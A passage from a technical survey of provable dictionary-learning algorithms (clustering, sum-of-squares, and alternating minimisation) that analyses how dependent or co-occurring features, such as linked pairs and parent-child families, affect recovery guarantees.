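| Joint probability of more features, relative to independence | at most a constant factor higher, for any ℓ features | at most o(n^(1/4)) times higher, for any three |
| Active features, up to a constant | min(√n/(μ log n), m^((ℓ−1)/(2ℓ−1))) | min(m^(1/4), n^(1/4−ε/2)/√μ) |
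| Error of each column | any δ | about k√μ/n^(1/4−ε/2) |

For class Γ with ℓ = 3, the number of samples must be of order

(m²/k²) log m + mk² log m + m log m log(1/δ).

The first term covers the samples needed to count common neighbors, the second those needed to reach the accuracy at which refinement can start, and the third those needed for refinement. With m = 10,000 and k = 20, the first two terms add up to about 39 million samples, ignoring the unknown constant. The algorithm compares every pair of samples, about 8 × 10¹⁴ comparisons in this case, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too slow for large problems. For larger ℓ, the theorem requires on the order of (m/k)^(ℓ−1) log m + mk² log m log(1/δ) samples, so allowing more active features requires many more samples. Class D requires the larger of (m²/k²) log m and mn^(3/2) log m log n/(k²μ) samples.

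Of the two theorems, the one without random signs requires sparser samples but allows more dependence between features. Without random signs, the Hanson-Wright step is not available, and the worst-case bound on the inner product limits k to about n^(1/4). But having fewer active features also makes accidental overlaps rarer. At k = m^(1/4), the two ways of reaching three unrelated samples are less likely than a true common feature by factors of m^(3/4) and m^(1/2), which allows larger lifts. The guarantee is less accurate, however, because more samples do not reduce the error below the bound in the table, and near the sparsity limit that bound is a constant.

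Class D also matters because many real features do not have random signs. Arora and colleagues report that K-SVD performed worse in their experiments when active coefficients had a nonzero mean, so the difficulty is not limited to their proof.

Both classes set only upper limits on co-occurrence, so they allow two features that never occur together. Earlier ICA algorithms need equalities instead. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan call the condition of class Γ approximate ℓ-wise independence, and they warn that supports chosen by an adversary could produce false clusters.

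Class D and class Γ allow nearly the same conditional co-occurrence, which is lift times frequency, although class D sounds much more permissive. In class Γ, the lift is at most a constant and the frequency is of order k/m, which is below 1/√n at the permitted sparsity. In class D, adding an unrelated third feature to a pair gives a triple with the same lift, so the n^(1/4) limit on triples also applies to pairs. The frequency at that theorem's sparsity is at most about n^(1/4)/n, so the product is again below 1/√n. In 10,000 dimensions, two features can share at most roughly 1 percent of their activations under either theorem.

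### The linked pair

Example (a) satisfies both co-occurrence conditions. In example (b), class Γ with a constant of 10 allows c to be at most 0.02.

For a single pair of features, the algorithm itself tolerates more than this. Arora and colleagues do not treat this case, but we can follow their steps. Let u and v share only feature 1, and let w contain feature 2 without feature 1. A sample that contains both features is a common neighbor of all three, and a fraction c of the samples in cluster 1 contain both. So w has about c times as many common neighbors with u and v as a true member of cluster 1 has. With the published threshold of a tenth, the algorithm wrongly adds w to cluster 1 once c exceeds about 0.1. A threshold of one half would raise this limit to about c = 0.5.

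Beyond that point, the algorithm returns one merged cluster for both features. The two features have equal variance within the cluster, so its top singular vector could be any direction in the plane spanned by their columns. If the columns are not quite orthogonal, the vector is close to their sum or difference, which is the same incorrect result that the fourth moment gives above c = 1/3.

The theorem needs its stricter limit because it must hold when every feature has many partners. The relevant quantity is then the total probability, given feature 1, of finding any of the features in w, of which there can be up to k. One partner with c = 0.05 is harmless, but twenty in the same sample would bring the total to about 1.

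### The parent and its children

In example (c), the parent and each child have a lift of m/k, which is 500. The example falls outside class Γ, which requires the lift to stay constant as the dictionary grows, because m/k is at least √m when k is below √m. It also falls outside class D, which limits the lift to n^(1/4), because k is at most n^(1/4) and m is at least n, so the lift is at least n^(3/4). The two children never occur together, which both classes allow.

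The method would find the parent and miss both children, the reverse of the sparsest-row argument. Two samples that share a child also share the parent, so the children have no identifying pairs. The parent has many, because samples with different children can share the parent alone. In a large dictionary with such a family and values of +1 and −1, the algorithm collects the parent's full cluster from any pair in it, even if cancellation removes some edges. Within this cluster the parent has variance 1 and each child has variance 1/2, so the top singular vector is close to the parent's column.

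If no value is ever negative, the parent's column suffers too. Suppose all active values are +1 and the columns are orthonormal. Leaving the other features aside, each sample in the parent's cluster is then the parent's column plus one child's, and the top singular vector is

(2a_parent + a_child1 + a_child2)/√6.

Its inner product with the parent's column is 0.82.

Arora and colleagues remark that their clustering bounds hold whenever two samples are about k times less likely to share several features than to share one, which they say can be true even with significant positive correlation. Example (c) meets this looser criterion, since two of its samples share exactly one feature about 49 times as often as they share more. But the criterion averages over all samples, and one family among 10,000 features barely changes the average. So most features can be recoverable while the children of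 a particular parent are not.

### A parent that is active in half of the samples

The lift between a parent and its child is 1 divided by the parent's frequency. A parent that is active in half of all samples has a lift of only 2 with each of its children, however rare they are. These pairs satisfy the lift condition of both classes, even though the children are never active without the parent. Grammatical or stylistic features of text could plausibly be this common.

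Such a parent breaks the assumption that every feature has frequency of order k/m, and it also corrupts the clusters for unrelated features. Suppose two samples share an unrelated feature i and lack the parent, while a third contains the parent but not i. Half of all samples with i also contain the parent, and those samples are common neighbors of all three. The algorithm therefore adds the third sample to the cluster for i, along with every other sample that contains the parent. Each cluster then consists almost entirely of samples with the parent, and its top singular vector is the parent's direction, so the algorithm would return nearly the same column over and over.

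In both this case and the linked pair, a false member enters the cluster of i when the probability of the other feature given i exceeds the threshold. The algorithm therefore depends on conditional co-occurrence, which a bound on lift controls only if all features are rare. This is why the theorems also need the frequency assumption. The lecture notes *Detecting overlapping communities, and theoretical frameworks for learning deep nets and dictionaries* (Arora and Simchowitz, 2015) express this as a requirement that samples spread fairly evenly over the clusters. According to the notes, the lecturer knows of no method for recovering arbitrary clusters from the graph.

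A very common parent is easy to remove, however. With random signs, it has a variance of 1/2 along its own direction, far more than any other feature, so principal component analysis would find it. Projecting this direction out of every sample removes the edges that the parent creates, and its children can then have identifying pairs. The same idea could help in example (c) once the algorithm has found the parent, but one would have to identify which of the columns found so far is a parent and repeat the projection for every family. Neither theorem covers this kind of procedure.

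### The more restricted supports of Agarwal and colleagues

Agarwal and colleagues build the same graph but test its edges differently. For each edge, they collect the common neighbors of its two samples, divide them into random pairs, and check whether more than 61 in 64 of these pairs are joined by an edge. If so, they take the top singular vector of the collected samples as a column.

Their supports are uniformly random sets of exactly k features, so of the three examples only the fixed-size version of (a) qualifies. The number of active features can grow only like n^(1/4) or m^(1/4), whichever is smaller. The proof also requires k³ to be at most m/1536, which for k = 20 means a dictionary of more than 12 million features. But the number of samples needed is almost linear in m, while Arora and colleagues need roughly m². The recovered columns are approximate, and more samples do not remove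 the error. If the nonzero coefficients are all +1 or −1, a second stage estimates them by sparse regression, rounds them, and solves for the dictionary exactly. This stage requires even fewer active features, of order n^(1/5) or m^(1/6).

In a large enough dictionary, this test would give a false positive for a family like the one in (c). Suppose the two chosen samples share the parent but have different children. A sample that shares the parent and a child with one of them has an edge to that chosen sample only if the two shared features don't cancel. All collected samples with the same child therefore have the same sign relation between parent and child. They pass the test, and the top singular vector is the earlier mixture of all three columns, with a plus or minus sign before each child's column. Arora and colleagues' method avoids this because it adds samples with no direct edge to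 u or v, which restore the balance of signs.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that their analysis could extend to other supports if the samples containing each feature vary enough in their other features. The children in (c) would not meet such a condition, since all of their samples also contain the parent.

For incoherent dictionaries, neither method goes beyond about √n active features. *More Algorithms for Provable Dictionary Learning* (2014) notes that sparse recovery with a known dictionary works for a number of active features proportional to n, and raises the question of whether dictionary learning could too. The only positive result it cites is for dictionaries built from random sparse bipartite graphs, which real dictionaries probably do not resemble.

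## Sum-of-squares dictionary learning: weaker conditions on moments

The clustering algorithms can handle only up to about √n active features because they compare samples two at a time. Barak and colleagues combine all samples into one polynomial and search for its largest values with semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization over matrices. Their guarantee allows a small constant fraction of all features to be active at once and doesn't need incoherence. It also limits conditional co-occurrence instead of lift, which permits much more dependence. But the algorithm recovers the columns only approximately and is far too slow to use.

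### Nice distributions

Let d be an even number. Barak and colleagues call the distribution of the coefficients (d, τ)-nice if

- E[xᵢ^d] = 1 for every feature i,
- E[xᵢ^(d/2) xⱼ^(d/2)] ≤ τ for every two different features i and j, and
- the average of every non-square monomial of degree at most d is zero.

A monomial is a product of powers of coefficients, such as xᵢ²xⱼ², and it is non-square if any exponent is odd. The third condition holds for any supports if the coefficients have random signs. The first condition puts all features on the same scale, and the second limits the dependence between them. None of the conditions requires a coefficient to be exactly zero, so small amounts of noise can count as part of x.

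Suppose that every feature has frequency p and that its active values are +p^(−1/d) or −p^(−1/d) with equal probability. Then

E[xᵢ^d] = p · p⁻¹ = 1

E[xᵢ^(d/2) xⱼ^(d/2)] = pᵢⱼ/p = c,

where c is the conditional co-occurrence of the two features. (If d/2 is odd, the signs make the second average zero, so one should take absolute values.) The pair condition therefore requires exactly that c is at most τ. Schramm and Steurer (2017), in *Fast and robust tensor decomposition with applications to dictionary learning*, state this case explicitly for d = 4.

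With τ = 0.05, two features of frequency 0.002 can have a lift of 25. τ can stay constant as the dimension grows, unlike the limit of about 1/√n in the clustering theorems.

If the pair condition holds for every pair, it also limits how many features can be active. When one feature is active, the expected number of other active features is at most τ(m − 1). Independent features have c = p = k/m, so k can be as large as τm. For m = n = 10,000 and τ = 0.05, that is 500 active features, five times √n.

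Barak and colleagues' formal definition is stricter. It applies the bound τ to every monomial of degree d except the pure powers xᵢ^d, including uneven ones such as xᵢ²xⱼ^(d−2) and those with three or more features. They show that the pair condition implies this with τ^(4/d) in place of τ. The bound does not weaken when all features have the same frequency and values of constant size, because the average of any such monomial is the probability that all its features are active, divided by p, and this quotient is at most c. A bound on pairs then also covers larger groups, whereas class Γ requires separate bounds for them.

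The formal definition also requires the same conditions at every smaller even order, after multiplying all coefficients by one common factor. This requirement matters when features have different frequencies.

### The moment polynomial

For a direction u, let P(u) be the average of ⟨y, u⟩^d over the samples. Take d = 4 and write wᵢ for ⟨aᵢ, u⟩². Since non-square monomials average to zero, the expected value of P(u) is

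Σᵢ wᵢ² + 3 Σᵢ≠ⱼ E[xᵢ²xⱼ²] wᵢwⱼ.

A method needs the first sum to find the columns. The second is an error caused by features that occur together. It is at most 3τ(Σᵢ wᵢ)², and for a unit vector u the weights wᵢ add up to at most σ, the largest factor by which A can increase a vector's squared length. The error therefore lies between 0 and 3τσ². If the columns spread evenly over all directions, σ equals m/n. For general d, Barak and colleagues prove that P(u) is Σᵢ⟨aᵢ, u⟩^d plus an error between 0 and τσ^d d^d, apart from sampling error.

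This bound does not depend on how many partners a feature has. A direction's total weight across all columns is at most σ, which limits the combined contribution of many partners. In clustering, by contrast, many weak partners could together corrupt a cluster.

More samples do not reduce the error, because it comes from dependence. The error can also be much larger than the sum Σᵢ⟨aᵢ, u⟩^d itself. In a typical direction u, this sum is roughly m/n^(d/2), which is 0.0001 for d = 4 and m = n = 10,000. If τ is 0.01, the error can determine the shape of P almost everywhere and create many local maxima unrelated to the columns. Barak and colleagues therefore think local search is unlikely to achieve a guarantee like theirs.

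The largest values of P are still informative. At a true column, P is at least 1. If u has a squared inner product of at most 1 − ε with every column, then

Σᵢ⟨aᵢ, u⟩^d ≤ maxᵢ ⟨aᵢ, u⟩^(d−2) · Σᵢ⟨aᵢ, u⟩² ≤ (1 − ε)^((d−2)/2) σ.

For large enough d this is well below 1, so if the error is also small, only directions close to a column can have values near 1. With orthonormal columns, σ is 1 and d = 4 is enough. Any direction that maximizes the fourth moment then has a squared inner product of at least 1 − 3τ with some column.

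### Sum-of-squares relaxations

Maximizing such a polynomial over unit vectors is NP-hard in general. The sum-of-squares method replaces this problem with an easier one.

Suppose we look for a probability distribution over unit vectors u that maximizes the average of P(u). The best distribution puts all its weight on the maximizers of P, so this is no easier than the original problem. But the average of P is a linear function of the distribution's moments, such as the averages of u₁⁴ and u₁²u₂². Maximizing it would be simple if we could efficiently check whether a list of numbers is the list of moments of some distribution, but no efficient check is known.

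The relaxation uses a weaker check, which accepts any list of values for the monomials up to some degree r, provided that the implied average of 1 is 1 and the implied average of q(u)² is nonnegative for every polynomial q of degree at most r/2. Such a list is called a pseudo-distribution of degree r, and its implied averages, written Ẽ, are called pseudo-expectations. To keep u on the unit sphere, the program also requires Ẽ[(‖u‖² − 1)q(u)] = 0 for every q of degree at most r − 2.

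We can write the list as a matrix with one row and one column for each monomial of degree at most r/2. The condition on squares means this matrix has no negative eigenvalues, which semidefinite programming can enforce. The running time is n^O(r). For n = 10,000 and r = 4, the matrix already has about 50 million rows.

A pseudo-distribution may not correspond to any real distribution, so one can't draw vectors from it. But its pseudo-expectations satisfy every inequality that has a sum-of-squares proof of low enough degree. For example, ab ≤ a²/2 + b²/2 because the right side minus the left side is (a − b)²/2. The pseudo-expectation of that square is nonnegative, so the inequality still holds when each side is replaced by its pseudo-expectation.

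Barak and colleagues first show how to find a column when the program returns an actual distribution, then rewrite each step of the argument as a sum-of-squares proof. The bound in the previous subsection contains a maximum over columns, which is not a polynomial, so they replace the maximum with a sum of powers of order log m, which is close to it.

### Extracting a column

If the program returns an actual distribution, spread evenly over the columns and their negatives, then its mean is zero. Its second-moment matrix is (1/m)Σᵢaᵢaᵢᵀ, which mixes all columns and may be just a multiple of the identity. The algorithm therefore has to break the symmetry so that one column dominates.

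The algorithm draws t random Gaussian vectors v₁, …, v_t, where t is of order log n, forms the product W(u) = ⟨v₁, u⟩ ⋯ ⟨v_t, u⟩, and computes the matrix Ẽ[W(u)² uuᵀ]. If the distribution is spread evenly over the columns aᵢ, this matrix equals (1/m)Σᵢ W(aᵢ)² aᵢaᵢᵀ. With small probability, every factor of W(a₁) has absolute value at least 2, which makes W much larger at a₁ than at the other columns. The matrix is then almost a multiple of a₁a₁ᵀ, so its top eigenvector is close to a₁.

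The probability of success is inverse polynomial in m, so the algorithm tries many times and checks each candidate by evaluating P. After it finds a vector s, it adds the constraint ⟨s, u⟩² ≤ 1 − γ, for a suitable γ, to exclude directions close to s, and solves the program again. It stops when no pseudo-distribution satisfies all constraints.

The rough constants in Barak and colleagues' sketch show how much computation this takes. The sketch compares a factor of at least 2 at the chosen column with an average factor below 1.9 at the others. For m = 10,000, about 90 such factors are needed before the chosen column's product exceeds the others by √m. The probability that all 90 are at least 2 in magnitude is about 10⁻¹²¹.

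When τ is smaller, the samples can break the symmetry. The algorithm then forms W² as a product of factors ⟨y, u⟩², where each y is a random sample. If all the chosen samples contain feature i, each factor gives aᵢ about 1/τ times as much weight as unrelated directions, instead of a constant multiple. Up to a constant factor, log m / log(1/τ) samples are then enough. If τ = n^(−δ) for a fixed δ, this number does not grow with the dictionary's size, and the algorithm takes polynomial time. Limited dependence is essential here too, because a feature that is usually active with i would receive nearly the same weight.

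### What the theorem guarantees

Barak and colleagues prove that for any fixed accuracy ε, overcompleteness σ and δ > 0, there is a d for which their algorithm works in polynomial time on all (d, n^(−δ))-nice distributions. If τ is a small enough constant instead of n^(−δ), the algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time, n^O(log n). In both cases, every true column has an output vector whose squared inner product with it is at least 1 − ε, and every output vector meets the same bound with some true column.

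The theorem does not require incoherence, but it also does not guarantee that nearly parallel columns will be separated. If the directions for jazz and Coltrane were almost the same, a single output vector could be close to both and satisfy the guarantee for each.

Accuracy is also limited, because ε must be a constant and the exponent of the running time grows as ε shrinks. Barak and colleagues say that exact recovery is impossible under assumptions this weak, even with unlimited computing time. They suggest using the output as a starting point for local search when stronger assumptions hold. Approximate columns can be enough to decide whether a feature is active in a typical sample.

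Higher accuracy also allows less dependence. The theorem needs d to be of order (log σ)/ε and τ to be exponentially small in d. For σ = 2 and ε = 0.1, the argument above needs d = 16, because 2 · 0.9⁷ is about 0.96 and a smaller exponent would give a value above 1. The sharpest form of the error bound at d = 16 is about 5 × 10⁸ · τ, which must be below the remaining 0.04. So τ would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁰, whereas even example (a) has τ = 0.002. Much of this strictness comes from slack in the proof, which uses the same bound for all monomials, although those with many features have much smaller averages in (a).

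Part of the restriction is real, however. For a linked pair with orthonormal columns and values of constant size, the direction halfway between the columns has a larger d-th moment than the columns themselves once c exceeds

1 / (1 + 2^(d/2 − 1)).

This gives the earlier thresholds of 1/3 for the fourth moment and 1/5 for the sixth. At d = 16, the threshold is 1/129. An overcomplete dictionary needs a high d to keep the maxima near the columns, and a high d makes the method sensitive to features that occur together.

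### Faster algorithms

*Polynomial-time tensor decompositions with sum-of-squares* (Ma, Shi and Steurer, 2016) reduced the running time for constant τ from quasi-polynomial to polynomial. Its dictionary learning theorem uses the same nice distributions. For errors of order √η in the columns, the theorem requires moments of order d = O((log σ)/η) and τ at most d^(−O(d)), and the algorithm uses n^O(d) samples and time.

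The improvement is in how they extract a column. The earlier algorithm multiplies many random functions until almost all the weight is on one column. Ma and colleagues need only a slight preference for one column, which they get from a single random vector g. For a distribution spread evenly over n orthonormal columns,

E[⟨g, u⟩uuᵀ] = (1/n) Σᵢ ⟨g, aᵢ⟩ aᵢaᵢᵀ,

and the eigenvectors of this matrix are the columns. This is the idea behind Jennrich's algorithm, a classical method for decomposing tensors. It isn't safe for every pseudo-distribution that fits the constraints. For example, each column may be shifted slightly by the same vector w, and w can then dominate the matrix. Ma and colleagues prevent this by requiring that Ẽ[uuᵀ] has no eigenvalue above 1/n. This forces the pseudo-distribution to spread evenly over the columns and leaves no room for a strong common direction.

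Schramm and Steurer replace the semidefinite program with a few projections that need only eigenvectors, and then run Jennrich's algorithm. For orthonormal dictionaries and τ below some fixed constant, their method recovers 99 percent of the columns, and each estimate has a squared inner product of at least 1 − O(τ) with the true column. The theorem doesn't specify which columns may be missing. For a square dictionary, the method needs on the order of n³ samples and n⁷ steps, up to logarithmic factors, although Schramm and Steurer suspect that about n² samples would be enough. Whitening extends the result to any linearly independent columns, but not to overcomplete dictionaries.

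*A Robust Spectral Algorithm for Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition* (Hopkins, Schramm and Shi, 2022) gives another method that avoids semidefinite programming. It takes about m²n³ steps and works for almost all sets of up to about n² columns. Hopkins and colleagues estimate that the algorithm of Ma and colleagues takes at least mn²⁴ steps. With 10,000 dimensions and about as many columns, that is at least 10¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with about 10²⁰ for the faster method. But the faster method's main theorem tolerates an error of only about 1/log n, and it concerns tensors, so it does not directly give a dictionary learning guarantee for dependent features. Hopkins and colleagues wrote that the strongest polynomial-time guarantees for overcomplete dictionary learning still relied on sum-of-squares.

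None of these results removes the limit on accuracy. Novikov and White (2022), in *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime*, point out that even with n^0.99 active features, sum-of-squares methods need more than polynomial time to reach an error that shrinks like 1/log n. Their algorithm reaches any accuracy in polynomial time for dictionaries with a strong form of RIP, and allows almost as many active features as dimensions. It weights all samples by their inner product with one chosen sample, which makes the columns active in that sample stand out in the covariance. The algorithm uses this to find the span of those columns, then compares the spans from different samples to recover the individual columns.

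However, Novikov and White again require nearly independent features. They assume that each support is a uniformly random set of fixed size, which holds only in the version of example (a) with such supports. Their last step also cannot isolate a child in example (c), because the spaces of any two samples that share the child also share the parent's direction.

### The linked pair and the family

Ignoring the tiny constants, example (a) is nice with τ = 0.002, and example (b) is nice with τ = max(c, 0.002). As c increases, example (b) requires a theorem that allows a higher τ, until the pair thresholds make recovery from moments impossible. Like the other moment methods, this one averages over all samples, so badly chosen supports can still cause errors. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan later addressed this by testing each candidate column against the distribution of individual inner products.

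Example (c) is harder to classify because its features have different frequencies. Suppose that the active values of each feature have size pᵢ^(−1/d), so that E[xᵢ^d] = 1 for all of them. For d = 4, this makes the children's values 19 percent larger than the parent's. The average in the pair condition becomes

pᵢⱼ / √(pᵢpⱼ),

which is the geometric mean of the two conditional co-occurrences. For the parent and a child, these are 1/2 and 1, so the result is 0.71. The theorem requires a small constant, so the family fails. The fourth moment confirms this: it is 1 at the columns but 1.56 halfway between the parent and a child.

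The formal definition gives an even larger value at higher orders. The average of x_parent² x_child^(d−2) is 2^(−2/d), which is 0.84 for d = 8 and approaches 1 as d grows.

A child that never occurs without its parent can still satisfy the pair condition. If the parent has q equally frequent children, the average is 1/√q, which is 0.32 for ten children and 0.05 for 400. An average of 0.32 is just low enough for the fourth moment to peak at the true columns when they are orthonormal. By contrast, the basic theorem of Peng and colleagues rules out such a child however rare it is.

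But rescaling to satisfy the condition at one order breaks it at others. If each feature has a constant size when active, the features can have equal moments at two different orders only if they are equally frequent. Barak and colleagues note that their results still hold if the moments differ by constant factors. This covers a parent twice as frequent as its children, but gives little guarantee for one that is hundreds of times as frequent.

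In real data, a rare feature may not have larger values to make up for its rarity. If all active values have the same size, E[xᵢ^d] is proportional to the feature's frequency. This has the same effect on P as giving rare features shorter columns. Barak and colleagues explain that their algorithm then finds only the longest columns, which here belong to the most frequent features. Where P reaches 1 for these features, it reaches only 0.01 for a feature a hundred times rarer, and an error of size τ can easily hide that.

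To find rarer features, they suggest lowering the value that P(u) must reach. But then directions far from a frequent feature's column can also qualify. With d = 4 and a required value of 0.01, any direction whose squared inner product with a frequent column is at least 0.1 qualifies. The algorithm has to exclude all of these directions, and it would lose any rare feature among them. The guarantee for unequal lengths therefore needs incoherence after all, and the limit becomes stricter as the lengths differ more.

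In example (c) with values of +1 and −1 and orthonormal columns, searching for the most frequent features first doesn't find the parent. If w is the weight on the parent and 1 − w the weight on one child, the fourth moment is

0.001 · (1 + 4w − 3w²).

This is 0.002 at the parent's column but 0.0023 at w = 2/3. The direction with the largest fourth moment in the dataset is therefore a mixture of parent and child, and its inner product with the parent's column is 0.82. The family fails with or without rescaling.

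### Features that are never negative

All of these results require the non-square moments to vanish. Barak and colleagues point out that subtracting one sample from another always makes each coefficient symmetric. The difference of y = Ax and y′ = Ax′ is A(x − x′), a sample from the same dictionary with about twice as many active features. Each entry of x − x′ is as likely to be positive as negative, even if x has no negative entries. Novikov and White suggest the same step for their model.

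For dependent features, this is not enough. Write z = x − x′, where x and x′ are independent samples of the coefficients. Then

E[zᵢzⱼ] = E[xᵢxⱼ] − E[xᵢ]E[xⱼ] − E[xᵢ]E[xⱼ] + E[xᵢxⱼ] = 2 Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The two middle terms come from products of x with x′, which are independent. If active values have mean b and don't depend on each other or on the support, the covariance is b²(pᵢⱼ − pᵢpⱼ), which is zero only if b is zero or the lift is 1. The monomial zᵢzⱼ is non-square, so any pair of nonnegative features with a lift other than 1 violates the third condition.

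The subtraction makes each feature symmetric by itself, but the theorem requires the sign of each feature to be independent of the others. Features that tend to occur together also tend to have the same sign in the difference, positive if both come from x and negative if both come from x′. Multiplying each sample by a random sign has the same weakness, because it flips all features at once.

For active values of exactly 1, the table compares the size of this violation with the dependence that the theorem allows. It gives the rescaled pair average for random signs at d = 4, which is ideally zero but can be as large as τ. It also gives the correlation that remains after subtracting samples of nonnegative features. The theorem requires this correlation to be zero.

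| Example | Pair average with random signs | Correlation left after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| (a), any two features | 0.002 | 0 |
| (b), linked pair | c | (c − 0.002)/0.998 |
| (c), parent and child | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (c), the two children | 0 | −0.001 |

So a pair with c = 0.05 has almost the same number in both columns, but only the number in the first column is an acceptable error. Barak and colleagues allow non-square moments to differ from zero only by an amount that shrinks polynomially with n. Fixed-size supports, as in Novikov and White's model, produce a correlation of −1/(m − 1), which is about −0.0001 for m = 10,000. A fixed positive correlation between two features does not shrink as n grows.

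The limit is stricter for non-square averages because many small violations can together produce an error that grows with the size of the dictionary. In the polynomial, the permitted averages multiply squared inner products, which add up to at most σ over the whole dictionary. Non-square averages can multiply plain inner products, whose absolute values can add up to √(σm).

A single linked pair shows the effect on a small scale. With orthonormal columns and active values of 1, the fourth moment of the differences in the plane of the pair is, up to scale and for small p,

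1 + 4cs + (6c − 2)s², where s = u₁u₂.

The true columns are at s = 0. With random signs, the middle term is absent and the columns are the maxima until c reaches 1/3. With nonnegative features, the middle term moves the maxima away from the columns for every c above zero. At c = 0.1, each maximum is about 8 degrees from its column, toward the other column. At c = 1/5, the two maxima merge in the direction of the sum of the columns.

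For one pair with a small c, such a tilt could fall within the error that a constant-accuracy guarantee allows. The tilt grows roughly as the square root of the number of partners. If a feature has 25 otherwise unrelated partners at c = 0.05, its maximum moves by about 16 degrees, compared with 3 for a single partner. Barak and colleagues leave open whether the condition on non-square moments is unavoidable or whether another method could do without it.

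## Gradient and alternating methods: pairwise conditions and unequal frequencies

In practice, most people learn dictionaries with an alternating method rather than clustering or sum-of-squares. They start with a guess at the dictionary, use it to estimate each sample's coefficients, adjust the columns to reduce the reconstruction error, and repeat. Olshausen and Field's original method works this way, as do K-SVD, the Method of Optimal Directions (MOD) and Online Dictionary Learning (ODL). Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015) report in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* that such heuristics are faster, need fewer samples and give better solutions than the algorithms with proofs, which by then included the clustering methods, and they try to explain why.

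The heuristics minimise the sum of ‖y − Ax‖² over the samples, with a limit on the number of nonzero coefficients. With the coefficients fixed, this sum is convex in the dictionary and easy to minimise. It isn't convex in the dictionary and coefficients jointly, so the result depends on the starting point. For example, two estimated columns may converge to the same true column, leaving another true column unrecovered. Ruetz and Schnass (2023), in *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning*, note that one can construct incoherent starting dictionaries from which MOD and ODL both converge to a wrong answer.

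The proofs by Arora and colleagues and by Ruetz and Schnass both assume a starting dictionary that is already close to the true one. Random starts often work too, but Arora and colleagues could not explain why. *Iterative Atom Refinement* (2026), which proposes a different method, still describes the rigorous guarantees for standard alternating methods as local.

### Reading off the coefficients

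Arora and colleagues assume that every feature has a frequency of order k/m and that every two features occur together with probability of order k²/m². The lift of a pair must therefore lie between two positive constants. As stated, the assumption excludes pairs that never occur together, but the main steps of the proof use only the upper limit. The main algorithm requires no condition on groups of three or more features. Given the support, the values have mean zero, variance 1 and magnitude at least C, and are pairwise independent. The number of active features can be at most a small constant times √n/(μ log n), and m can be at most a constant times n.

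Let bᵢ be the current estimate of the column aᵢ, and B the matrix of all the estimates. The algorithm computes ⟨bᵢ, y⟩ for each feature, keeps the values larger than C/2 in magnitude as coefficients, and sets the rest to zero. Each inner product is

⟨bᵢ, y⟩ = ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩xⱼ.

The threshold gives the correct supports and signs if the sum on the right stays small. Random signs cancel most of the sum, and the rest is small enough if every estimate is within a small constant times 1/log n of its true column, which is why the analysis needs good initial estimates. Co-occurrence doesn't matter in this step, just as it doesn't when the clustering algorithm compares two samples.

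### The expected update of one column

The algorithm then adds to bᵢ a multiple η of the average of (y − Bx̂) · sign(x̂ᵢ), where x̂ holds the estimated coefficients. Suppose that the supports and signs are correct and the values are +1 and −1. The reconstruction Bx̂ is the sum of bⱼ⟨bⱼ, y⟩ over the active features. Multiplying by the sign of xᵢ and averaging over the random signs removes every true column except aᵢ. What remains is aᵢ minus the sum of bⱼ⟨bⱼ, aᵢ⟩ over the active features. Whenever feature i is active, this sum includes bᵢ, and it includes bⱼ in a fraction pᵢⱼ/pᵢ of cases. The expected new column is therefore

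bᵢ + ηpᵢ ( aᵢ − ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩bᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (pᵢⱼ/pᵢ)⟨bⱼ, aᵢ⟩bⱼ ).

The first two terms in the parentheses move bᵢ towards aᵢ, and the last is an error caused by other features. Feature j's part in this error is weighted by its conditional co-occurrence given i, multiplied by the overlap between its current estimate and aᵢ. Because of this overlap, the algorithm attributes part of feature i's contribution to feature j and subtracts it from the sample, so that part is missing from the update to bᵢ. This happens more often with features that frequently occur alongside feature i, so they distort the estimate more.

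The proof bounds the length of this error by the largest conditional co-occurrence times the largest factor by which B can increase a vector's squared length. These are of order k/m and m/n, so the error is at most of order k/n. Each step shrinks the distance to the true columns by a constant factor until that distance is about k/n. With mk new samples per step, up to logarithmic factors, the guaranteed final error is of order √(k/n).

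A second version of the algorithm removes most of this bias. When updating bᵢ, it first subtracts the component along bᵢ from every other estimate. What remains of each estimate has an overlap with aᵢ that goes to zero as bᵢ approaches aᵢ, and the final error is smaller than any inverse power of n.

### The examples from a good start

For a single linked pair, the update tolerates far more dependence than the theorem allows. Take example (b) with orthonormal columns and ignore the other features. Suppose b₁ has a small component e₁ along a₂, and b₂ has a small component e₂ along a₁. To first order, one step changes them by

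e₁: −ηp(e₁ + ce₂)

e₂: −ηp(e₂ + ce₁).

The sum e₁ + e₂ shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 + c, and the difference e₁ − e₂ shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 − c. The difference measures a rotation of both columns in their plane. It shrinks for every c below 1, but at c = 0.99 it shrinks a hundred times more slowly than for unrelated features. At c = 1 it doesn't shrink, because the rotated columns reconstruct every sample perfectly.

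The fourth moment fails at c = 1/3. The alternating method can work at larger c because its threshold uses a minimum size for the values to identify the samples that contain only one of the two features. With values of +1 and −1, the threshold identifies these samples correctly for rotations of up to about 24 degrees.

If the true columns have a small inner product h, the final estimates are off by about c|h|/(1 + c). In 4,096 dimensions, two random columns typically have an inner product of 1/64, so even c = 0.5 gives an error of only 0.005.

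In example (c), the parent's column receives twice as many updates as a child's. With orthonormal columns, the slowest error between the parent and a child shrinks at 0.38 times the rate for an independent feature as rare as the child. The two children never occur together, so they don't interfere with each other's updates. All three columns therefore converge from a good start, even though neither child ever occurs without the parent.

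But this result depends partly on orthogonality. If the parent and child columns have inner product h, the update converges to the exact parent and to the part of the child's column that is orthogonal to the parent, rescaled to length 1. This holds for |h| below 1/2, beyond which the threshold makes mistakes. The inner product of the estimated child with the true one is √(1 − h²). In an incoherent dictionary, h is small, so the estimate is close to the true column. If the direction for Coltrane contained much of the direction for jazz, however, the method would learn only what distinguishes Coltrane from other jazz.

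The version with less bias avoids orthogonalising the child in this way but barely corrects the child's column. For a linked feature, its rate of correction is proportional to 1 minus the conditional co-occurrence. From child to parent, this rate is zero to first order, so any initial error in the child's column along the parent's direction remains. The guarantee that the error vanishes depends on the limit on co-occurrence, which this family violates.

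### Finding the start

To get a starting dictionary, Arora and colleagues choose two samples, u and v, and compute

M = E[⟨y, u⟩⟨y, v⟩yyᵀ]

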